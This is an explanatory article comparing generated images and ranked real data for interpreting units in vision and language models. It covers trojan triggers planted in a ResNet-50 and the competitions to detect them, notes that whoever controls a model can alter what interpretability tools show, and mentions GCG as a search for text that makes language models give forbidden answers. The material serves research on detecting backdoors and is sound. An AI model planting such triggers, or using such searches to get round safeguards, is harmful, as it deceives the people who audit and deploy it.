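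The answer for weighted sums is "no", even though activation maximisation recovered the weights of the toy unit 3x₁ + 4x₂ up to a common factor, because the theorem uses a different limit on the input. It lets each number vary between 0 and 1, so the extremes lie at the corners of a square. The units x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have their minimum, 0, at (0, 1) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Limiting the input's length instead would give each unit a different best input. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make prediction possible in such cases.

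### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case. For each rule, the proof constructs a unit for which the rule fails, but it doesn't show how often training produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

In experiments, people predict activations from generated images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of interpreting the images may work for some units and fail for others, and nobody can tell in advance which units it will work for. This is true, but the experiments averaged over many units. If misleading units were as common in trained networks as helpful ones, the average would have been close to chance. Misleading units are therefore probably a minority, at least for the extreme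 photographs used in those experiments.

The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and the researchers tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which human scores already existed. They started from photographs that strongly activate a unit, ran gradient ascent for 512 steps, and measured how much the gradient turned between steps, since a gradient that turns little suggests a nearly linear unit. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). But the relation was weaker when the measure included all the steps, and a second measure of linearity showed no relation. The researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

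The theorem also applies to rankings of real images. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near those points. Suppose the top nine photographs in a dataset all show lines with a bend of at least 0.99. Both the late and the early unit would then have activations between 0.98 and 1, and a person who saw only these photographs could not tell the units apart.

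Data can still be used to test an explanation, though this argument is reasoning and not a published result. A researcher with a dataset can set some inputs aside, write an explanation from the rest, use it to predict the activations on the held-out inputs, and measure the error. A single photograph with a bend of 0.5 would distinguish the late unit from the early one. If errors lie between 0 and 1, a random sample of 1,000 held-out inputs gives the average error to within about 0.05, with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the function. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about the largest error over all possible inputs. The measured average applies only to inputs like those in the dataset.

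Predictions made from an explanation also have to have a smaller average error than always predicting 0. Many units are inactive for most inputs, so someone who always predicts 0 can have a small average error without understanding anything.

The held-out test works just as well for an explanation that came from generated images, so the advantage comes from having data to test on, not from ranking. Someone who has the network but no dataset can still draw some inputs and measure the activations.

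### Checking a curve detector

Olah and colleagues wrote in *Feature Visualization* that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They noted that it usually gives one extreme example, whereas a dataset shows what activates a unit to different degrees. These caveats answer the theorem better than they answer the layer-by-layer check, because Olah and colleagues also claimed that generated images show what a network really responds to, and low similarity in the middle layers is evidence against that. The two sides are close on what to do in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, and always together with real examples.

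Some uses of generated images don't even require them to represent the inputs that a neuron usually receives. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* uses such images as names for neurons, because hundreds of index numbers are hard to remember.

*Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), is probably the most thorough comparison of generated images with units' ordinary behaviour. They studied ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron's generated image shows curves at a different angle. They recognised that a neuron could behave quite differently at lower activations, a possibility that also follows from the theorem, and looked most closely at neuron 379.

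This neuron was active in 11% of cases. The researchers sampled real image patches from its whole range, including the negative sums that the network replaces with zero. Curves like the one in the generated image produced the highest values. Imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle, produced weaker activations. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines, and the most negative ones from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

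Many of the top patches showed clocks, so someone looking only at the ranking might have concluded that the neuron detected clocks. To see what in each patch had activated the neuron, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the neuron's weights and generated an image from the result. These images showed the curves.

One of the researchers then sorted over 800 patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, without seeing the activations. The categories matched different ranges of activation well. However, strong activations are so rare that most of the patches labelled as curves would be ones that activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors, and turned to a measure that gives more weight to strong activations.

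Suppose that 90 patches have an activation of 10 and three have an activation of 300. Each group adds 900 to the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's activation. The other 45% came from patches that a person had labelled as something else. Cammarata and colleagues found subtle curves in many of these too, and they may well be right. But they used generated images to help find those curves, so this part of the evidence is not independent of the method they were checking.

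The drawn stimuli are more convincing. The researchers drew curves with every combination of angle and bend. The curves that produced the strongest activations, up to 24 standard deviations above the average for real images, had about the same angle and bend as the curve in the generated image. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners into curves. Colour and brightness made little difference. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up, neurons with hand-written weights gave roughly the same responses to drawn curves as the trained ones did, which is a much more demanding test than agreement at the maximum.

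The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or bend could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which the generated images don't explain. The generated images also contain small lines at right angles to the curve. These may reflect real objects, such as wheels with spokes, or be a side effect of how the network computes curves.

In the next layer, 4a, neuron 406 looked like a detector for upward curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Real images from the dataset changed that interpretation because they showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

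These results are compatible with the low scores that Geirhos and colleagues reported. Curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, whereas Geirhos and colleagues generated images for units at the output end of the network. Cammarata and colleagues also spent months on one small family of neurons, so their study shows that a generated image can represent a neuron's ordinary behaviour, but not how often it does.

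### Agreement for concept directions

*Probing the Probes* compares the two kinds of image for concept directions late in a ResNet50. For each of 148 concepts, the researchers found a direction in two ways. One used only whole images with and without the concept, while the other also used outlines of the object.

For "car", the real images that best matched the whole-image direction showed streets with buildings and plants, while those that best matched the outline direction showed shiny car parts. Judged by eye, the generated images differed in a similar way. Those for the whole-image directions had more road around cars, more water around boats and more grass or hay around horses. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also shows generated images beside the real image segments that best match a concept, and concludes from looking at them that the generated images reflect the concept.

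*Probing the Probes* also reports a measurement that supports the generated images. The researchers replaced the background of each test photograph with a random one and retested how well the directions detected the concepts. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the whole-image directions, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but only from 63% to 59% for the outline directions. The extra background in the generated images therefore did reflect something the whole-image directions depended on. The researchers found real examples less effective at exposing such dependence, though generated images missed some of it too. For "building", heat maps showed that a direction often relied on the upper corners of a photograph, perhaps as a sign of sky, and this was hard to see in either the real examples or the generated images.

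Someone who controls a model can change the images that either kind of method shows without changing the model's ordinary behaviour. Agreement between the two kinds of image is therefore reassuring only if nobody has tampered with the model.

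## Can either kind of method find a fault that the available data does not show?

Generated images can help people find a fault that no available photograph shows, but people often don't recognise what the images depict. In the main test, people using the best single method chose the right answer 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of the faults that researchers have found in ordinary networks were visible in the training data once somebody knew what to look for.

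### The argument for generation

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that dataset-based tools can only show how a network behaves on features the dataset contains. Suppose a classifier labels any wallet with a green star as an orangutan. If the dataset has no such wallet, the classifier's accuracy looks normal, and the images that most activate its "orangutan" unit show orangutans. A search over all possible images could find such a wallet, though it might not.

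They add that people who already have photographs of a failure may learn as much by testing the network on them as by using an interpretability tool. On this view, such tools are most valuable for failures that nobody has photographed.

However, a search that can reach an image won't necessarily end there. Gradient ascent on the "orangutan" unit climbs towards a peak, and the highest peaks may well look like orangutans. Even if the search does produce the star, somebody has to recognise it.

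### Twelve faults with known causes

Casper and colleagues tested this with trojans, which are hidden faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain feature, the trigger, is present. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 12 triggers of three types. Because they knew all the triggers, they could check people's answers about them.

| Type | Triggers | How often the trigger causes the wrong answer |
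|---|---|---|
| Patch (a small picture placed in the photograph) | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style (a change to the look of the whole photograph) | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object (something already in the photograph) | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network classify a photograph as "bullfrog", and a fork makes it classify one as "cicada". Half of the patches and styles work on any photograph, while the rest work only on photographs of one class. The green star, for instance, works only on wallets.

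One thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options. The images had been made for the affected class, so participants did not have to work out which of the 1,000 classes had a fault.

Four of the methods were versions of activation maximisation. They maximised either the score of the affected class or the ten units in the second-to-last layer that raised this score most. The search adjusted either the strengths of waves, as in the method of Olah and colleagues, or a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

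The other methods search for something to add to a photograph. TABOR searches for a small overlay that causes the wrong answer, and an adversarial patch is a square of pixels that causes that answer in many photographs. Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but a learned image generator produces them. Casper and colleagues tested an existing version, which adjusts the generator's internal activations, and a new one, which retrains the generator. They also introduced SNAFUE, which uses generated patches to find real images with a similar effect.

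Averaging the results for each type of trigger gives the following percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Waves, class score | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| CPPN, class score | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
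| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People did no better than guessing with the wave-based method, which most of the experiments on predicting activations had used. The CPPN version maximised the same class score in the same network, but people gave three times as many correct answers with it. Whether people could recognise a fault therefore depended heavily on the image prior.

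### Misleading pictures

For each of the eight patches and natural objects, at least one method led 69% or more of its group to the right answer, but the method that did so varied. For the fork, 98% of people were right with one version of the feature-level adversaries and 1% with the other. For the strawberry, 10% were right with the first version and 69% with the second.

A score of 1% is far below what guessing would give, so these images misled nearly everyone into choosing a wrong answer. Someone investigating a real fault would have no known answer for checking which of two convincing sets of images to believe.

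Combining the methods only partly solved this problem. On the eight patches and natural objects, the group that saw the results of all the methods was right 70% of the time, while picking the best method for each trigger in hindsight would have given 89%. Over all 12 triggers, this group's lead over the best single method was not statistically significant.

None of the methods worked reliably for styles. The highest score for any style was 45%, for jellybeans with TABOR, and most others were near or below chance. A style has no outline or position, so people may have found little to recognise in the images.

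Images for inner units helped less than images for the class score. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through many units together, and that each unit also responds to things unrelated to the trigger. If so, it would be hard to find a fault by examining units one at a time.

### The missing comparison with a ranking

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 data-dependent tools that produce a heat map of which parts of a photograph mattered to the network's answer. They gave each tool photographs that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well its map matched the position of the patch. Most hardly beat a simple program that marks edges, and only occlusion beat it consistently.

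This shows that many heat maps locate a trigger poorly, even in photographs that contain it. No participants saw the heat maps, so the study doesn't show that people do better with generated images than with real data. It also didn't include a ranking of top-activating images, the most obvious data-dependent method.

A ranking might have revealed the faults involving natural objects. ImageNet has no class for forks, but the study's figures suggest that a fork appears in at least one in 1,500 of its photographs, or about 33 of the 50,000 validation images. If the network labels 31% of these "cicada", that gives about ten forks. The validation set has 50 photographs of real cicadas, so someone who looked through everything labeled "cicada" would see roughly one fork for every five cicadas. The forks might not reach the top nine, but they would be easy to spot if the correctly classified photographs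 were left out.

The best generation method scored highest on the natural objects, with 80% correct, compared with 51% for patches. The patch results are better evidence for the argument, however, because ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain these particular pictures. With CPPN images of the class score, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji and 73% the green star. In at least these two cases, people recognised a generated image of something that the ordinary data almost certainly lacked.

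Casper and colleagues caution that the test covers only 12 triggers and that the multiple-choice format may have affected the results. Networks also tend to learn trojans very strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up with two challenges. The first was to beat the 49% on the same 12 triggers, with 100 new people judging each entry. Yun and colleagues set a new record by modifying the retrained generator. Style triggers remained hard to identify.

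The 12 triggers were public by then, so entrants could adjust their methods until the right objects appeared. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives an example of how such tuning can mislead. It describes a US government programme that tests automatic detectors, which estimate the probability that a network contains a trojan but don't have to name the trigger. One analysis combined several detectors and compared their prediction errors on the networks used for tuning with their errors on networks held back until later. The error measure changed by 13% on average for the best single detectors, but by 60% for one kind of combination. (Another analysis in the same report had more success with combinations, especially of detectors from different teams.)

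The second challenge avoids this problem because the network also had four secret triggers, all natural objects. Entrants could use any method to guess them. They had no list of options, which is closer to real debugging. However, the entrants were specialists rather than members of the public.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained generator (Yun and colleagues) | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
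| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD (Moore and colleagues) | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, counts "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct, which makes 15 of the 20 guesses right. Some wrong guesses may still point to something the network learned. The potted plant makes the network output "punching bag", and boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags. An image of boxing gloves could therefore reflect an ordinary association, even though it was the wrong answer here.

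Tagade and Rumbelow similarly found that when they maximised the class score, the ordinary features of the class tended to hide the trigger. They reduced this tendency by changing the objective, but did not eliminate it. Yun and colleagues and the FEUD team instead penalised images that resembled the affected class.

TextCAVs got all four right without generating any images. It uses the image-and-text model CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the class score. It needs no photographs of the concept, but the right word has to be on the list of candidates, which came from a language model.

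Both entries with perfect scores also compared the faulty network with one that didn't have the trojans. TextCAVs, for instance, looked for words that affected the faulty network more than they affected a normal ImageNet classifier. Such a comparison is a big advantage that an engineer may not have. If a fault comes from the training photographs, other networks trained on them probably share it, and the comparison would hide it.

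FEUD optimises a patch, describes it in words with the help of CLIP, and redraws it with a diffusion model. The resulting picture can be readable but misleading, because a diffusion model can make a detailed picture from a wrong caption as easily as from a right one. In *FEUD*, Moore and Shriver list the captions for all the triggers. The caption for the green star mentions a "green star shaped object", which is easy to match to the trigger. The elephant skin trigger makes the network output "ice cream", and its caption describes a plate of food with a banana. The caption for the jaguar style trigger describes a dog, and the affected class is a breed of dog.

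### Dumbbells with arms

None of this shows how often generated images expose faults in networks that nobody has tampered with. The best-known example comes from *Inceptionism* (2015), in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, working at Google, generated images for the class "dumbbell". They started from noise and required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs. The images contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

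If so, the association was already in the data. The top-ranked photographs would also contain arms, but they wouldn't show whether the arms affected the score. The generated images are more informative because the search didn't start from a photograph, and a preference for smooth pixels can't produce an arm, but they don't show how much the arm matters. Mordvintsev and colleagues report no test with photographs of dumbbells alone or arms alone.

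*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) includes such a check. The method changes a real photograph until the network gives a different answer. When the researchers chose "granny smith", a kind of apple, as the new answer, text resembling a watermark appeared in the images. They then looked through the 1,300 training photographs of this class and found watermarks in 90, including 53 from the photo agency iStockphoto. Adding the iStockphoto watermark to test photographs made the network mistake more of them for Granny Smith apples.

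This fault was in the training data too, but was easy to overlook. Nine randomly chosen photographs of the class have a slightly better than even chance of containing no watermark. Nine photographs chosen by a ranking could have been more or less likely to include one.

The clearest example of a fault that the data almost certainly didn't show comes from the work on activation atlases, where pasting a baseball onto an image of a grey whale made the network label it a "great white shark". Casper and colleagues list nine successful cases of this kind from three earlier studies. People had found those cases by interpreting pictures and trying out ideas, but SNAFUE found working images for all nine without human help.

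### Watermarks and backgrounds in the top-ranked images

Rankings have also exposed faults of this kind. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes unit 341, which seemed to respond to watermarks. In the 500 images that activated it most, the unit consistently responded to text in or over the picture. The images came from only a fraction of ImageNet's classes, so a watermark gives the network a useful clue to the class. *Mark My Words* (2023) cites earlier work that linked Chinese watermarks to the class "carton".

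Ranking photographs by how strongly they activate a unit helps here because the photographs come from several classes. If some show apples and others show boxes, the watermark is one of the few things they share. In a ranking for "granny smith" alone, all the photographs would share the apple as well.

Researchers have used rankings on a large scale to separate the core features of a class from spurious ones. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), an earlier project had people label the five most relevant units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, 1,160 unit-class pairs in total. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) describes the approach, in which people see real images with heat maps alongside versions that an optimiser has changed to raise the unit's activation, so the labels don't show how well rankings work on their own.

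*Spuriosity Rankings* shows the images of a class that activate the unit least alongside those that activate it most. If the top images show waterbirds on water and the bottom ones show them on land, a viewer can see that the background differs while the kind of object stays the same. This makes a spurious feature easier to recognise without generating new images.

### Would a larger dataset do as well?

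A larger collection can include pictures that the original dataset lacks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) first identified suspicious features from the training images that activated them most. It then ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by how strongly they activated each feature, and checked up to 625 of the top results that the network assigned to the affected class. It kept photographs that didn't show the class's object but that several other classifiers also assigned to that class. The resulting test set covers 100 classes.

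These photographs show the fault directly. Many training photographs of white sharks, for example, also contain a cage. A picture of an empty cage can show whether the network needs the shark, which a picture containing both can't. The other classifiers made the same mistakes, so comparing two ImageNet networks, as the winners of the competition did, would probably have missed them.

Size helps less with very rare things. If a fraction f of all photographs shows the trigger, the probability that a random collection of N photographs contains at least one is

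1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| How common the trigger is | 50,000 photographs | 9 million photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 5% | over 99.9% |
| One in 10 million | 0.5% | 59% |
| One in a billion | 0.005% | 0.9% |

Combinations quickly become rare. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a wallet and one in 10,000 shows a green star, and the two are unrelated, only one in 10 million shows both. That photograph would still have to stand out among all the photographs of real orangutans.

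By the earlier estimate, generating one image for each of 1,000 classes, at 2,560 steps per image, takes nearly as much computation as ranking all of OpenImages, so computation is not a strong argument against using the larger dataset.

Another option is to build the missing combinations by pasting one picture into another. Casper and colleagues used a pool of about 265,000 real images, and trying each of them in 50 photographs would take 13 million runs for a single class. SNAFUE instead generates ten patches and tries only the 300 real images whose activations are most similar to theirs. This takes 15,000 runs, plus the computation needed to generate the patches.

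In an ordinary network, this search found that adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope can make the network label it "carton", which Casper and colleagues attribute to a bias in the dataset. On the benchmark's natural objects, SNAFUE's real images helped people almost as much as the best generated ones (77% correct versus 80%).

SNAFUE did much worse when its pool probably had no good match. Only 4% of the people who saw its images identified the green star, compared with 73% of those who saw the CPPN images. Someone could add a few hundred stickers to the pool, including green stars, but only if they already suspected stickers.

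## How do the two approaches work in language models?

Ranking works much the same way for text as for images, but generating an input is harder because text can't change gradually. Researchers therefore mostly explain units in language models by ranking real text, and a second language model usually writes the label.

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each unit has a separate activation at every token. In most language models, this activation depends on that token and all the tokens before it.

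### From a corpus to a label

The probing dataset is a large collection of text. A program runs the text through the model, records the unit's activation on every token, and keeps the passages with the highest activations. It then marks the active tokens in each passage so a reader can look for what they share.

People can't label every unit in a large model themselves. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues proposed having another language model write the labels. For each neuron in GPT-2, they gave GPT-4, a much larger model, the passages that activated it most and its activity on each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the neuron.

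A language model also does the scoring. It receives only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. The following example uses correlation as the score, for a neuron that responds to plums but not to pears.

| | We | ate | plums | and | pears | today | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
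| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "fruit" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Predicted from "plums" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The label "fruit" fits every active token, so someone checking it against the top passages would probably accept it. The label is too broad, but the score shows this only because the text happens to include pears.

OpenAI, which did the work, released labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in its announcement (republished by AI Singapore, 2024) that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label using the neuron's activations on them.

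*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to GPT-4's labels for neurons in a larger version of GPT-2. It checked whether each neuron was active on all text that refers to the concept in its label, and on no other text. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. Intervening on the neurons also gave little or no evidence that the model used them to process those concepts. Neurons are often polysemantic, so some of these failures may be due to the choice to label individual neurons. Most later work labels sparse autoencoder features instead.

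### Which passages should the labeller see?

A label based on the few passages that activate a feature most strongly can miss its weaker responses, as with images. One remedy is to sample from further down the ranking. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MaxAct*, which stores a feature's top 1,000 activations and picks 15 of them uniformly at random.

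Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran MaxAct* on a corpus of 2.3 billion tokens. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, it has about 2.3 million activations in that corpus, so even the top 1,000 come from the extreme end of the range, the strongest 0.04%.

For their own method, CircuitLens, they sampled from the whole range. They divided the activations into 20 bands by strength and gave each activation in a band of n activations the weight

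1/n^0.9

A band with 10,000 weak activations then has a total weight of 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, and a band with 10 strong ones has a total weight of 10^0.1, or about 1.3. The first pick is about twice as likely to come from the band of weak activations. If every activation had equal weight, it would be 1,000 times as likely.

A language model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the token on which a unit is active may not be the one that caused the activation. Images mostly don't have this problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues studied a feature that was often active on words such as "and", "our" and "the" in passages about anatomy. A labeller who sees only the marked words has to guess that anatomy is the common subject. CircuitLens instead calculates which earlier tokens contributed most to the activation, hides the rest, and groups the passages by how the activation came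 about. This grouping resembles the way DUNE splits the units of an image model.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The choice of corpus can matter even more than the number of passages. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from four corpora (624,712 sentences in total) by the activations of neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. They took one activation per sentence, from a special marker that BERT adds to its input.

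Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus:

- In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event.
- In novels, they showed somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a bag.

The model was the same each time. Someone who used only one of these corpora would have had no reason to doubt the label.

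To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two people examined each set.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of cases | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

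The sentences that most strongly activated random directions looked as meaningful as those that most strongly activated individual neurons, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found with images. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" suggests that geometry partly explains why the top sentences can show a different pattern in each corpus. If we rank a country's towns by how far north-east they are, the top ten are close together, so they probably have a similar climate and similar food. The lists for France and Japan would each look coherent but have little in common. Similar sentences, like similar images, get similar activations, so the top ten often resemble one another. A second cause is that the four corpora occupy different regions of the space of activations, and a simple classifier could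 tell them apart with high accuracy. The third proposed cause is human error, since some people found patterns much more readily than others.

Pooling the corpora would only partly solve the problem. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of comparisons between two corpora. In the other 62%, one corpus would fill the top of the pooled ranking and hide the pattern found in the other.

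Some directions did have a consistent meaning across corpora. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, it rose steadily in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four. If the corpora were independent, their separate rates would imply only about 0.06%. Looking at a neuron's ten top sentences is therefore a poor way to find the information that does hold across corpora.

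The study covers one model and examines only one layer in detail. It uses whole sentences and neurons, whereas current work mostly uses single tokens and sparse autoencoder features. A more recent study shows that the advice to check a label on more than one corpus also applies to these features.

### Do labels hold in another language or script?

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. If a feature's label is "diseases and conditions", the feature should respond to a sentence about diseases in any language the model understands.

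Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne took 300 sentences, each in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic script. Each version also had a rewording and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the rewordings.

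He first compared the sets of features active at the end of each text, using intersection over union (the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either).

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only | 0.73 |
| Wording only | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

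An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation share far more features than two unrelated sentences do, which suggests that many features correspond to meaning.

He then tested the labels of features that were active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian translation, using only features whose automatic labels described content. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores top passages and labels for the features of many models. A miss means the feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

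| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the reworded English ones. Part of this gap comes from how the features were selected. Every feature had already responded to the sentence in English and Russian, but none had to respond to it in Serbian. Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper bound.

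The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. In layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), although the sentences differed only in script. The order of the miss rates fits how common each language and script is on the web, where English accounts for at least 40% of pages, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. But Karne doesn't know what share of the model's training data each made up.

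The test also measures only the last token. A feature for Olympic athletes might respond to the word "skier" early in a Serbian sentence and be inactive by the end, which would count as a miss. Another feature with a similar meaning may also have responded instead. The results still show that a label can be accurate for a feature's top passages, as Karne found in a manual check, without showing where the feature stops responding. Labels from two different language models led to the same result, so a better labeller with the same passages probably wouldn't help, but passages in several languages might.

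### Why text has no small steps

Activation maximisation makes thousands of tiny changes to an image's pixels, and the result of each change is still an image. Text can't be changed this gradually because there is no word 1% of the way from "dog" to "cat".

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and researchers can adjust these numbers along the gradient. The result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, and replacing it with the nearest real token can lose most of the activation. Earlier researchers had the same problem with BERT.

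Trying every replacement is too expensive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 12 tokens has 600,000 versions that differ in at most one position, and there are more than 10⁵⁶ possible texts. The gradient can narrow the choice. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing the embedding e with e′ changes the activation by approximately

g · (e′ − e)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose that the current token has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, 1).

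| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (3, 0) | +4 | −1 |
| Token B | (1, 2) | +2 | +3 |
| Token C | (0, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The estimate is exact only for very small steps, and a swap is a large step. Here it correctly rules out C but wrongly ranks A above B. The program therefore has to run the most promising replacements through the model and measure the activation.

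### Breeding prompts

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) built a search on this idea in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. They started from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding text that makes a language model produce forbidden answers. On its own, GCG tends to produce gibberish, similar to the noise in early generated images.

Their remedy is to penalise text that a language model finds improbable:

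L(t) = a(t) − λc(t)

Here a(t) is the unit's activation on the text t, and c(t) is the cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 40, the cross-entropy is ln 40, or about 3.7. The average cross-entropy for 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large public corpus, is also about 3.7. Thompson and colleagues consider values below 6 normal.

The best value of λ differs from unit to unit, so the method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

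1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. Use the gradient to find the 512 most promising tokens for each position of each text.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one token with one from these lists.
4. Run all 256 copies through the model, and measure their activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest L.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a total of 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts but one, which helps the search to escape from dead ends.

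Two of the texts that the search produced for one neuron show why several values of λ are useful.

| End of the text | Activation | Cross-entropy | L with λ = 0.1 | L with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| "Thedate*KKril%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

The weak penalty favours the jumbled text, and the strong penalty favours the readable one. A researcher can see that both contain "example".

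### What the prompts found beyond the corpus

This neuron is in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times for it. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". It responded especially strongly to combinations that hardly anyone would write, such as "ie for example". This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases.

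Thompson and colleagues compared the generated texts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile. Among texts with a cross-entropy of about 4, the generated ones reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the real ones. The search therefore found fairly normal text that activates the neuron more than anything in a large corpus did. Thompson and colleagues accept that dataset examples could have provided many of the same insights. The odd combinations are the clearest addition from the search.

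Like other extreme examples, the prompts also don't show what activates the neuron more weakly. Activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases about examples, but many other kinds of text produced activations up to 5. A single run could also mislead, because the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs. For a second neuron, the search again produced higher activations than the corpus, but the researchers couldn't work out what the neuron responds to.

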